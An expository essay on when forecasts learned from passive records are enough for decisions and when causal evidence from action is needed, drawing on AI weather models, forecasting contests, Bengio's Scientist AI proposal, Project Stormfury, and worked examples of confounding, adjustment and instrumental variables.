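Sun and colleagues tested a more serious weakness by removing the strongest storms from FourCastNet's training data. They deleted every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly the Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other networks on the full record, and on a version with the same number of snapshots deleted at random while keeping the strong storms. They trained five copies of each network from different random starting weights.

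They then tried the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. For one of these, Hurricane Lee in 2023, each version made 255 forecasts, using five copies of the network and 51 slightly different starting states. Almost all the forecasts from the networks trained on data that included strong storms reached Category 5 pressure, below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the network trained without strong storms first weakened Lee, and none went below 980 hPa in five days. The random deletions did almost no harm, so the problem was the missing storms, not the smaller amount of data.

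The networks trained without strong storms scored about as well as the others on everyday global weather, weaker storms and even storm tracks, so daily tests would not have revealed their failure on strong storms. The forecasts gave no warning either, because they predicted a moderate storm with no sign that a stronger one was possible. This is a significant objection to relying on a long record of good scores, since most days in that record were ordinary.

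The network did better when the researchers deleted strong storms only from the Western Pacific, which had about half of the total. It still predicted that every Category 5 storm there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 storms it did about as well as the network trained on the full record. It had evidently learned something from hurricanes elsewhere that also applied to typhoons. But low pressure in winter storms outside the tropics did not help, probably because those storms get their energy differently.

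FourCastNet is an old model by 2026, and Sun and colleagues chose it partly because it took little compute to train 25 times. They expect newer models to share the weakness, but they call this speculation. Google's model succeeded with Hurricane Melissa, a Category 5 storm in 2025, but its training data contained other Category 5 storms, so this doesn't show whether newer models share the weakness. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence, finding that physics-based models still do better on weather that breaks local records.

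Acting may not fix this, because nobody can produce a Category 5 hurricane for a network to learn from. Sun and colleagues suggest generating artificial ones with physics-based models, which would bring in experimental knowledge indirectly. Equations for how air and water vapour behave can still hold in a storm stronger than any on record, because people tested them in other settings. The argument for acting is much stronger in fields where people can produce the missing cases themselves.

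### Changing the model's weather

Even if researchers can't experiment on the atmosphere, they can intervene in a model of it by imposing a change on its starting state or climate and seeing how the forecast responds. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam (2024) did this with Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. When they added a patch of steady heating in the tropics, for example, the model produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts. Sun and colleagues point out that the disturbances were unlike anything in the training data, so the network could not have found a matching day and copied what followed.

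Thomas Rackow and colleagues (2024) tested three learned weather models in the pre-industrial climate, the present climate, and a future climate 2.9 °C warmer. The models made skilful short-range forecasts in all three, but in the warmer climate two of them drifted towards the cooler temperatures of their training data. This drift matters little for tomorrow's forecast, but it could be a serious problem when projecting the effects of an emissions policy over fifty years.

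In another test that went badly, Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) made tiny changes to the starting state in Pangu-Weather, and the differences grew far too slowly. In physics-based models such differences grow quickly at first, which is why nobody can forecast the weather indefinitely far ahead. If Pangu-Weather were right, there would be no such limit. So a model that forecasts very well from realistic starting states can still respond wrongly to a small change in them. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that winds and pressures near the centre of a storm did not balance as physics requires, even in the networks that predicted the storm's strength fairly well.

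These tests support the limited conclusion that weather models trained on passive records contain some real information about cause and effect. The models' forecast scores do not show how much. Nearly all the tests compare the models with another model or a physical theory, because nobody has run the experiments on the real atmosphere.

In *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026), small changes to the model's starting state make Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, turn west and hit the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure is more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. This could help a city plan for a storm it has never had, but the city would have to trust the model's physics, because no record contains that storm.

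### Forecasting world events

Some forecasters predict elections, wars and interest rates well from public information, even though people cause these, unlike the weather or the movements of the planets. In a tournament that the American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", ordinary volunteers who read the news, gave probabilities and waited for the outcomes. Their Brier scores were much better than other people's year after year.

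AI systems now enter similar contests. A fair contest uses questions about the future, since a language model may have read the answers to questions about the past. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of human entrants. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its ongoing test of language models. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101 (lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25). The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, give or take about a year.

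This is strong evidence that a system can learn a lot about human affairs by reading. But most contest questions are about what will happen, and policymakers often need to know what would happen if they took a particular action. A system might correctly forecast that a central bank will cut interest rates and that unemployment will rise, but those forecasts might not show whether the cut will help, since central banks tend to cut rates when they expect trouble. Forecasts of human events, unlike forecasts of rain, can also change those events once people believe them.

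### A scientist that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build much more capable systems on prediction alone. With Michael Cohen, Damiano Fornasiere and other colleagues, he proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own and would not act. People could use it to help with research. They could also use it to estimate the probability that another AI system's planned action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability were too high.

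Estimating the harm from an action requires predicting the result of an intervention, and the barometer example shows how hard that can be with passive data. Suppose a Scientist AI has only the daily log of needle readings and storms, and initially gives equal weight to the theory that the weather moves the needle and the theory that the needle changes the weather. With the earlier figures, if someone forces the needle down, the chance of a storm is 10% under the first theory and 40% under the second, so the system should answer 25%. Another thousand years of the same log wouldn't change that answer, because both theories fit the log equally well.

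This is more honest than confidently giving the wrong answer, and it is an advantage of the proposal. But the user still doesn't know whether to touch the needle. A single record of someone pushing it could change the answer a great deal, even if the system didn't do the pushing. Bengio and his colleagues expect their system to help scientists plan experiments. Their proposal separates the predictor from the people who act, but it doesn't try to do without action.

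Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, supports part of this idea in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. He notes that most "prediction" in machine learning is what he calls postdiction, in which the model guesses something already settled, such as the next word of an existing text. Training therefore cannot reward the model for changing the world to make its guesses come true.

But Byrnes came to think that artificial general intelligence, a system with the broad abilities of a human mind, probably needs reinforcement learning too, though he once hoped that this kind of learning might be enough. In the design he prefers, one part learns a model of the world purely from its prediction errors, while the system as a whole uses reinforcement learning to plan and make decisions. He acknowledges that others disagree.

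Byrnes's doubt does not affect hurricane models, which can be useful without general intelligence. It is more of a problem for a Scientist AI, because developing theories requires deciding which ideas to pursue, and he sees decision-making as the role of reinforcement learning. Even if he is right, a system could make and test many of those decisions inside a computer, like the internal "actions" on Gwern's list, and still get all its evidence about the world from records.

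## The case that it depends on the decision

According to the third position, the kind of evidence needed depends on the decision. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town needs to know where a hurricane will go, and can rely on a forecast that nobody has tested by acting. An official deciding whether to pay for an attempt to weaken the hurricane needs evidence of what the attempt would do to it.

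### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) describes two people who would benefit from a study of rain. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which requires knowing whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. This person needs only the chance of rain, and can get it from anything that predicts rain well, including a barometer.

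The paper expresses the difference in a formula. Let X be the decision, Y the outcome (here, the amount of rain) and π the payoff, a measure of how well things turn out for the person deciding. Then

dπ/dX = (∂π/∂X)(Y) + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X).

The left side is the total change in the payoff from a small change in the decision. The first term on the right is the action's direct contribution when the amount of rain stays at Y, where (Y) means "at this value of Y", not "times Y". An umbrella is worth a lot in a downpour and is a nuisance on a dry day, so working out this term requires a forecast. The second term is the action's contribution through its effect on the rain. It is the value of a little more rain, ∂π/∂Y, multiplied by the amount of rain that the action produces, ∂Y/∂X, so working it out requires estimating a causal effect.

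The second term is zero if the action doesn't change the outcome, or if a change in the outcome wouldn't affect the payoff. Umbrellas don't affect rain, so the commuter needs only a forecast. For the rain dance, Kleinberg and colleagues set the first term to zero, because dancing could help only by bringing rain. A real dance would cost money, but it would cost the same in wet and dry weather, so a forecast isn't needed to estimate the cost. A forecast could still help a little, since a dance that worked would be worth less if plenty of rain was coming anyway.

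### What a forecast saves

The fruit grower who covered the trees against frost faced an umbrella problem. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this kind of calculation to Ångström in 1922.

Suppose a boatyard owner can haul the boats out of the water for 20 a day, and loses 100 whenever a storm catches them afloat. Let Y be 1 if a storm comes and 0 otherwise. Hauling the boats out changes the owner's payoff by −20 + 100Y, which is the first term of the formula, adapted to a yes-or-no choice. The second term is zero because moving boats does not affect storms. If the chance of a storm is p, the expected gain is −20 + 100p, so the owner should haul the boats out whenever p is above 0.2.

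Suppose storms come on 15 days in a 100-day season. A forecast gives 25 of the days a 48% chance of a storm and the other 75 a 4% chance. If these probabilities are accurate, storms come on 12 of the 25 higher-risk days and 3 of the other 75.

| Policy | Days with boats out | Storms that catch boats afloat | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always haul out | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Never haul out | 0 | 15 | 1,500 |
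| Follow the forecast | 25 | 3 | 800 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 15 | 0 | 300 |

Without a forecast, the owner's best policy is never to haul the boats out. Using the forecast saves 700 compared with that policy and 1,200 compared with always hauling them out. A perfect forecast would save 1,200 compared with never hauling them out, so this forecast achieves 58% of the possible saving.

The owner can calculate all of this from last season's forecasts and weather, without hauling out a boat. The owner can use the same records to correct for a forecaster's bias. If storms came on 48% of the days when the forecaster announced a 70% chance, the owner can treat a 70% forecast as 48% from then on.

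The records also show which users would gain nothing from a forecast. Richardson gives results for ECMWF's single yes-or-no forecasts, made five days ahead, of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in the winter of 2001–02. Users whose precautions cost about 30% of the possible loss got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. Those whose precautions cost less than 20% or more than 60% got none. Probability forecasts helped a wider range of users, because each could choose a different threshold. This matters in practice because the few published estimates of real cost-loss ratios are mostly low, such as 3% for drying raisins and 12.5% for gritting winter roads.

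### Trying to weaken hurricanes

From 1962 to 1983 the US government ran Project Stormfury, which tried to weaken hurricanes instead of predicting them. Aircraft dropped silver iodide into the clouds outside the eyewall, the ring of violent storms around a hurricane's calm centre. The silver iodide was supposed to make those clouds grow by freezing their supercooled water, which is liquid water below its freezing point. The growing clouds would then compete with the eyewall until a new, wider one formed. Wind in a wider ring should blow more slowly, much as a spinning skater slows down with arms outstretched. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, notes that even a 10% reduction in the strongest winds would have been worth the effort.

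Crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days. On four of those days the winds fell by 10 to 30%. The researchers blamed the other four days on faulty seeding or badly chosen storms, which let them count the successes as evidence for the theory without counting the failures against it. In December 1969 The Hindu reported that analysis strongly suggested seeding had weakened Hurricane Debbie, which crews had seeded twice that August.

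But a hurricane's winds also rise and fall without seeding. Suppose strong hurricanes lose 10% or more of their wind speed on one day in three, and each day is independent. Then even if seeding did nothing, the winds would fall that much on at least four of eight seeded days about 26% of the time. The researchers needed to know what each storm would have done without seeding, and they couldn't learn that from the wind measurements.

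More trials would have helped, but suitable hurricanes were rare. According to *Almost Science Fiction*, Senesac's history for the National Weather Service, a storm had to be intense, have a well-formed eye, lie within range of the aircraft and have less than a 10% chance of reaching land within a day. Researchers were cautious about land because in 1947 an earlier project had dropped dry ice into a hurricane that was heading out to sea, and the storm turned round and struck Savannah, Georgia. Many people blamed the seeding, though no one could tell from one storm whether they were right. Stormfury's researchers eventually realized that they would need several hundred experiments to prove their theory.

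They would also have needed a good comparison. Myron Tribus, an official at the US Department of Commerce, remarked in *Physical View of Cloud Seeding* that experimenters often flew about half their missions without seeding, to get randomized results. He accepted the statistics but doubted that they should follow this design regardless of expense. His doubt is reasonable when each flight is costly and seeding might save lives. Stormfury illustrates the opposite risk, since it worked on a treatment for two decades without managing to measure its effect.

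Much of the evidence against the theory came from passive observation. According to NOAA, measurements in unseeded hurricanes showed that they contain too much natural ice and too little supercooled water for seeding to have much chance of working, and that the apparent successes could have been natural changes. So Stormfury supports the view that some decisions require knowledge of an action's effect, but it is weak evidence that simply acting and seeing what happens is a good way to get that knowledge.

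A later paper, *Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?* (2012), co-written by the hurricane scientist Kerry Emanuel, considers another way to weaken hurricanes: cooling the sea off South Florida with wave-driven pumps. Without trying this on a real storm, the researchers used records of past hurricanes to estimate how a storm might develop, and a computer model of hurricanes to estimate how cooler water would change it. The second estimate depends on the model's physics because no one had treated any of the recorded storms this way.

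### The insurer and the seismologist

If decisions differ in this way, forecasting records may be a poor guide to whose advice to follow. *Forecasts are not enough*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of predicting the next earthquake above magnitude 8 in Chile. The essay proposes counting how many occurred in the past hundred years and using that frequency. An expert who understood the Earth's plates in great detail, but didn't know the dates of past earthquakes there, would forecast much worse. Someone selling earthquake insurance should therefore prefer the count. But anyone hoping to make earthquakes less frequent should listen to the expert, who knows far more about what causes them.

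The example shows that a forecast score may not reflect causal knowledge, though it is a little unfair to seismologists, who can look up the dates too. The essay's more realistic case is inflation, which depends on central banks, oil supplies, government spending and much else. An economist may understand one of these influences very well and still lose a forecasting contest to a statistical model fitted to past inflation, because the contest doesn't test that influence separately. Newton's mechanics would also do badly at predicting what a camera pointed out of a window will record. It worked well in astronomy partly because the solar system has few large bodies and little outside interference.

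Traders use both kinds of knowledge. Most have little influence on prices, so they can treat a price much as the boatyard owner treats a storm. The exception is price impact, the change in price that a trader's own order causes. According to the essay, trading firms study price impact in much more detail than the other causes of prices, because here their own actions change the outcome.

The essay also suggests that forecasting has failed to catch on in many organizations because their work is to change things, and a forecast doesn't show how. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay by someone who worked on spending policy at the British Treasury, instead attributes this to forecasters not learning how government offices work. Both explanations could be true, and neither essay offers a test to distinguish them.

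### Many conditional forecasts or one experiment

One possible way around the problem is to ask for conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. In an example from the economics article *Why forecast*, an unconditional forecast predicts the date of your death, while a conditional one predicts that you will die some years earlier if you smoke. If forecasters could supply a conditional forecast for every action an organization was considering, perhaps the organization could just choose the action with the best predicted outcome.

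In the comments on *Forecasts are not enough*, one reader suggested testing the essay's claim by giving forecasters harder causal questions, to see whether they lost their advantage over experts. The author expected forecasters to do well on any single question if they had a few hours for research, but thought an organization chooses among too many actions, too often, to commission a forecast for each. An expert's understanding is more practical because it covers many actions at once.

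A commenter replied that the number of actions isn't always large, since an election may depend on a few choices. The main problem, as with the words "calm down", is that cases where people take an action often differ in other ways from cases where they don't. Forecasters could try to remove these differences by making a separate forecast for each combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, and each needs one forecast with the action and one without, or 2,048 in all. The commenter concluded that "you can just run one RCT", a randomized controlled trial, which assigns the treatment at random.

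The commenter is right about the main problem, but one trial doesn't replace all 2,048 forecasts. It estimates the average effect of one action on the people in the trial, and it may be too small to show how the effect varies among 1,024 kinds of people. Also, no one can randomize the result of a national election. But where a trial is possible, asking experts to guess its result is a risky substitute for running it, as the title of *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* suggests.

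### Decisions that need both

Critics of the umbrella argument can say that few important decisions are so simple. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves write that a decision generally requires solving both problems, and their main example shows how hard the two are to separate. They studied hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They fitted a model to 65,395 patients' records to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery, then tested it on another 32,695 patients.

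Among the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that period. The researchers calculated that giving those operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk instead would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year.

The umbrella comparison is imperfect because surgery can affect whether the patient survives. The researchers left out deaths in the first month partly because surgery can kill the patient, but it can also affect survival later. The patients at highest risk might also be those surgery would help most. To check this, the researchers looked at how often patients had seen a doctor about joint pain, had physical therapy or received joint injections, and found no significant variation with predicted risk. This evidence is reassuring but indirect,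 since it measures how much treatment patients sought before the operation and not how much the operation helped.

The objection also applies beyond surgery. Even the commuter relies on the causal fact that umbrellas keep people dry, and the boatyard owner on the fact that storms can't damage boats on land. The formula takes the payoff as known, but people often know it only because somebody once acted and saw the result.

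A defender of the third position can accept all this. If earlier experience has already shown what the action does, a new forecasting model doesn't need its own trial. The knowledge doesn't have to be exact either. Suppose hauling the boats out prevents only a fraction e of the damage. On a day with a 48% chance of a storm, hauling them out saves 48e on average and costs 20, so it is worth doing if e is above 0.42. On a day with a 4% chance, it is never worth doing. The owner can therefore use the forecast in the same way whether the precaution prevents half the damage or all of it. A trial that measured e precisely would change the owner's decisions only if it gave a figure below 0.42.

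Some evidence suggests that predictions can also be very valuable in less clear-cut decisions. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on using algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found large benefits at no net cost to the government in every case. However, they did not recommend expanding these programmes immediately, and called for more work to develop and carefully evaluate such tools. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of judges' decisions to jail or release people before trial, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues similarly warn that the gains depend on a sound estimate of what would have happened under a different decision.

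An accurate forecast can lead to the wrong decision when the effect of acting varies from case to case. Suppose a hospital can send a nurse to visit one of two patients after they go home. The first has a 60% chance of returning to hospital within a month, and a visit would reduce it to 58%. The second has a 20% chance, and a visit would reduce it to 10%. A perfectly accurate risk score ranks the first patient higher, but a visit would reduce the second patient's risk by five times as much. To choose well, the hospital needs to know how much visits help each kind of patient, either from a trial or from records of earlier visits that allow a fair comparison.

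## Whether observed data can show what an action would do

A hospital might use its records of past nurse visits to estimate how much the visits help. People who think a model must be tested by acting doubt such records, because somebody chose which patients the nurse would see. Those who think observation is enough reply that statisticians can often correct for that choice. A worked example shows when the correction succeeds and when it can't.

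### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records on 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severe cases. Its doctors gave a drug to 500 of them, mostly severe cases.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

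The treated patients died more often than the untreated patients overall, 25% against 18%, but less often among both severe and mild cases. Severity made patients more likely to get the drug and also more likely to die. Statisticians call this confounding, which happens when a common cause of an action and its outcome makes the two vary together, apart from any effect of the action.

The hospital wants to know P(death | do(treat)), the death rate if it gave everyone the drug. Write x for the treatment, y for the outcome and z for severity. The calculation has three steps:

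1. Split the rate by severity: P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)), where Σ means adding up over the values of z.
2. The drug can't change how ill a patient was before taking it, so P(z | do(x)) is just P(z).
3. If, among equally severe cases, the doctors' choice had nothing to do with anything else that affects survival, then P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z), which is in the files.

The result is the adjustment formula:

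P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z).

The death rate would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% if everyone were treated and 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% if no one were. The misleading figure of 25% comes from weighting the same two death rates for treated patients differently, 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%, because 80% of the treated patients were severe cases. The hospital has learned from its files that the drug saves lives, without running a trial.

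The formula also requires both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity. If the doctors had treated every severe case, the records would contain no outcomes for severe cases without the drug. This is a problem of coverage, the extent to which the records include the actions and situations that a new policy would produce.

### When nobody recorded severity

If the files don't record severity, they contain only the bottom row of the table. Those figures fit the hospital just described, but they fit equally well a second hospital where doctors tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, and the drug raised the death rate from 18% to 25%. Treating everyone instead of no one would prevent 125 deaths per 1,000 patients in the first hospital and cause 70 more in the second. No calculation on the files can show which hospital they came from, and adding a million patients would only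 make the same percentages more precise.

The files do limit what the death rate could have been. If the hospital had treated everyone, 125 of the 500 patients who did get the drug would still have died, and the other 500 might all have lived or all have died. The death rate would therefore have been between 12.5% and 62.5%. By the same reasoning, it would have been between 9% and 59% if nobody had been treated. Because the two ranges overlap, the hospital can't tell from the files whether the drug helps.

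Recording severity doesn't rule out error, because the doctors may also have withheld the drug from frail patients, whom they expected to die anyway. The figures adjusted for severity would then make the drug look better than it is, and nothing in the table would reveal the mistake.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Gregory Cooper and colleagues encountered a real case of this while comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Their 1997 study used the records of about 14,000 patients. Rich Caruana, a member of the team, later described the results with other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but a program that learned readable rules from the same records had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

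Doctors explained that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The team assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that one mistake, but they couldn't inspect the network for others, so they recommended a less accurate model that they could inspect.

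The asthma prediction was correct for patients who received the usual hospital treatment, so testing it on more records would have confirmed it. But it was dangerously wrong about what would happen if a hospital used the score to send those patients home. The adjustment formula could not have helped much, since few patients with asthma had gone without the extra care. Because the doctors knew how hospitals had chosen the treatment, they could tell, without sending anyone home, that the records could not show what would happen.

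### Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl arranges questions about cause and effect on a ladder with three rungs. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) calls the rungs seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what can be predicted from an observation, such as whether a storm is likely when a barometer reads low. Doing covers what an action would cause, such as whether pushing the barometer's needle down would bring a storm. Imagining covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

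In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl argues, for example, that a seller can't tell from sales data alone what would happen if the price doubled, because customers may behave differently in response to the new price.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented drug that looks helpful but does harm overall, the reverse of the drug in the table. Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant people have high blood pressure.

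Nobody records resistance, but the adjustment formula still gives the right answer if the files include blood pressure. All the treated patients with high blood pressure survived, but only 1.6% of the other treated patients did. About 24% of the population has high blood pressure, so the formula gives 0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 1.6%, or about 25%. It is therefore enough for a hospital to record whatever the doctors based their choice on, even if other things also affect survival.

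The same invented population shows why imagining is a separate rung. About 89% of the patients who survived without the drug would have died if they had taken it. No trial could measure this directly, because nobody can give the same patient the drug and also withhold it. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate the figure only because they wrote the rules that determine who survives.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

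Such a set of rules, called a structural causal model, has a rule for each variable that sets its value from other variables and from unrecorded background factors. In the causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every such model, complete knowledge of one rung is not enough to answer every question on the rung above. For example, someone who knew every frequency in a population exactly would still not know what every action would do.

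"Almost every" means that if someone picked a model at random, using any smooth distribution, the chance of picking an exception would be zero, just as a point picked at random on a line has no chance of falling exactly at the middle. In one exception, one variable is a coin toss and the other always copies it, so experiments settle every question about what would have happened otherwise. Exceptions arise only when inferring what would have happened otherwise from experiments. Observations alone never settle the effects of every action, because every model has a rival that fits the same observations but predicts a different effect for some action.

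One of their examples shows how completely an effect can hide. Suppose a population contains four equally common kinds of patient:

- patients who will recover with or without treatment, and who get it;
- patients who will die with or without treatment, and who get it;
- patients who will recover with or without treatment, and who don't get it;
- patients whom the treatment would save, and who don't get it.

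A treatment can appear to do nothing in observed data even if giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate. For example, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients might recover, while three-quarters would recover if everyone were treated.

This theorem is the best formal support for the view that action is required, but Bareinboim and colleagues write that it is "not to be understood as a general impossibility result". It compares the true model with every other model that has the same variables, however implausible. Somebody who knows that the doctors prescribed according to blood pressure can reject most of those rivals, and the remaining models may all predict the same effect for the drug. Showing that they do, and that the effect can therefore be computed from the available data, is called identification.

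So records can show what an action would do only when combined with assumptions, and the dispute is then about where those assumptions come from. Some come from earlier experiments, which supports the view that a model must be tested by acting. Others come from knowing how people made their choices, as with the doctors and the asthma patients, and that knowledge may not require an experiment.

A different model design doesn't remove the need for assumptions. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue that a world model represents interventions "by construction" because it takes the action as a separate input. They concede that one trained on passive data may still learn false causes. A world model trained on the first hospital's files without severity would predict 25% and 18%, even if its builders labelled the input an action.

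### Working around a missing cause

Like the adjustment formula, matching similar patients works only if researchers know and measure every important common cause. *Inclusion of nonrandomized studies of interventions in systematic reviews of interventions*, guidance for a US health research agency, makes this point and lists several designs that can help when some of these causes are unknown or unmeasured.

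Many of these designs use natural experiments, in which something other than a researcher assigns the treatment in a way unrelated to the outcome. John Snow found one in London's cholera epidemic of 1854. Two companies supplied water to neighboring houses, but two years earlier only one of them had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. The move was an intervention that Snow only observed. He counted 37 deaths per 10,000 houses among that company's customers and 315 among the other's.

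Sometimes chance influences who gets a treatment without fully deciding it. Suppose patients arrive at a hospital without knowing which of two doctors is on duty. The first doctor gives 70% of patients a drug, and 21% of that doctor's patients die. The second gives it to 30%, and 26% die. The first doctor's treatment rate is 40 percentage points higher and death rate 5 points lower, so the drug's effect is 5/40, or 12.5 fewer deaths per 100 patients treated. This method is called instrumental variables, and the doctor on duty is the instrument. The figure applies only to patients whose treatment depended on which doctor they saw. It also assumes that the two doctors' care is otherwise equally good, and that the first doctor would give the drug to every patient the second would.

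Pearl's front-door formula uses a recorded step between the action and its outcome. His example is smoking, which might cause lung cancer by leaving tar in the lungs, while an unrecorded gene might make people both smoke and get cancer. Writing m for tar, the formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

Suppose half of people smoke, and 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. Among smokers, 30% of those with tar and 20% of those without it get cancer. Among non-smokers, 20% of those with tar and 10% of those without it do. So in the records, 28% of smokers and 12% of non-smokers get cancer. To find the effect of tar, average the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers, which gives 25% with tar and 15% without. If everyone smoked, the cancer rate would be 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 15% = 23%, and if nobody did, it would be 17%. Smoking therefore causes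 6 points of the 16-point gap in the records, and the gene causes the rest.

Observed data can show the effect of smoking on cancer even though nobody measured the gene, provided that smoking causes cancer only through tar, nothing unrecorded influences both smoking and tar, and the gene affects tar only through smoking. Few real problems meet all of these conditions.

Another group of methods infers the direction of causation from the shape of the random scatter, or noise. For example, if someone rolls a die and adds one to the score when a coin lands heads, the total exceeds the score by 0 or 1 with equal chance, whatever the score is. The scatter is uneven in the other direction, because a total of 4 can come from a score of 3 or 4, but a total of 7 can come only from a 6. A statistician who saw only the pairs of numbers could therefore work out that the total depends on the die and not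 the reverse. The method assumes that the effects of the cause and the noise simply add up and that nothing hidden affects both quantities. It also fails when the relation is a straight line and the cause and the noise both follow bell curves, because the scatter then looks the same in both directions. Joris Mooij and colleagues (2016) tried such methods on about 100 pairs of real-world quantities whose causal direction was known. The best method was right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

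### Training programmes

Researchers can test how well corrections work in practice by taking a question that a randomized trial has answered and trying to reach the same answer without randomization. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American programme that trained people who had very poor job prospects. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes his study and later researchers' responses to it.

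The trial showed that training raised men's yearly earnings by about $886 and women's by $851. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys and adjusted for differences such as age, schooling and race. The methods of the time gave widely varying estimates, many of which implied that training had greatly reduced earnings. The people surveyed were a poor match for the trainees, since men in the programme had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while men in the surveys had averaged $14,000 and $19,000.

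In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got much better results with some of the same men. They used earnings from two earlier years instead of one, and compared trainees only with survey members who had a similar propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics would be in the programme. Their estimates came close to the trial's result for this group, which was $1,794.

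Imbens and Xu repeated the comparison with ten methods, some of them recent. With one survey, several methods gave estimates near the trial's $1,794, though the raw difference in earnings between trainees and survey members was −$8,497. They then ran a placebo test, estimating the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The trial data correctly showed almost no effect, but every method gave a large negative effect when applied to the survey data. The trainees and survey members must still have differed in some way that the adjustment missed, so the close match for later earnings was at least partly luck. With LaLonde's original group of men, the modern methods did not match the trial's estimate.

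The records were even less reliable about who would gain most, which is what the hospital with one nurse needs to know. Estimates for different kinds of men ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817 in the trial, and from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102 in the survey comparison. Dropping people who had no close counterpart did bring the two sets of estimates closer together.

A placebo test requires no trial, so observers can use one to catch some of their own mistakes. Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a study of how lottery prizes affected the later earnings of players in Massachusetts. The data included six years of earlier earnings for each player, and the study passed the test easily. Passing makes its conclusions much more credible, though a placebo test can't rule out every hidden difference.

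### Advertising on Facebook

One could blame LaLonde's result on a lack of data, since he knew only a few facts about each person. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, had more than 5,000 facts about each Facebook user. They took 663 randomized advertising experiments, with a median of 7.3 million users each, and set aside the control groups. They then compared targeted users who saw an advertisement with targeted users who happened not to see it.

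They matched users by propensity score and also used double machine learning, which fits one model to predict who sees the advertisement and another to predict who buys, then looks for a link between the two models' errors. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the advertisement increased each outcome.

| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
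| Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser who relied on the better method would have believed that advertisements increased purchases almost five times as much as they actually did. In an earlier study of 15 Facebook experiments, Gordon and other colleagues (2019) had fewer facts about each user and also found that such methods often failed.

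Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook runs an auction each time it can show someone an advertisement, and the outcome depends partly on whether that person seems likely to respond. Facebook doesn't usually keep the details of each auction, so the 5,000 facts did not include everything that affected who saw which advertisement. The estimates were better for campaigns aimed at a broad public than for those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser.

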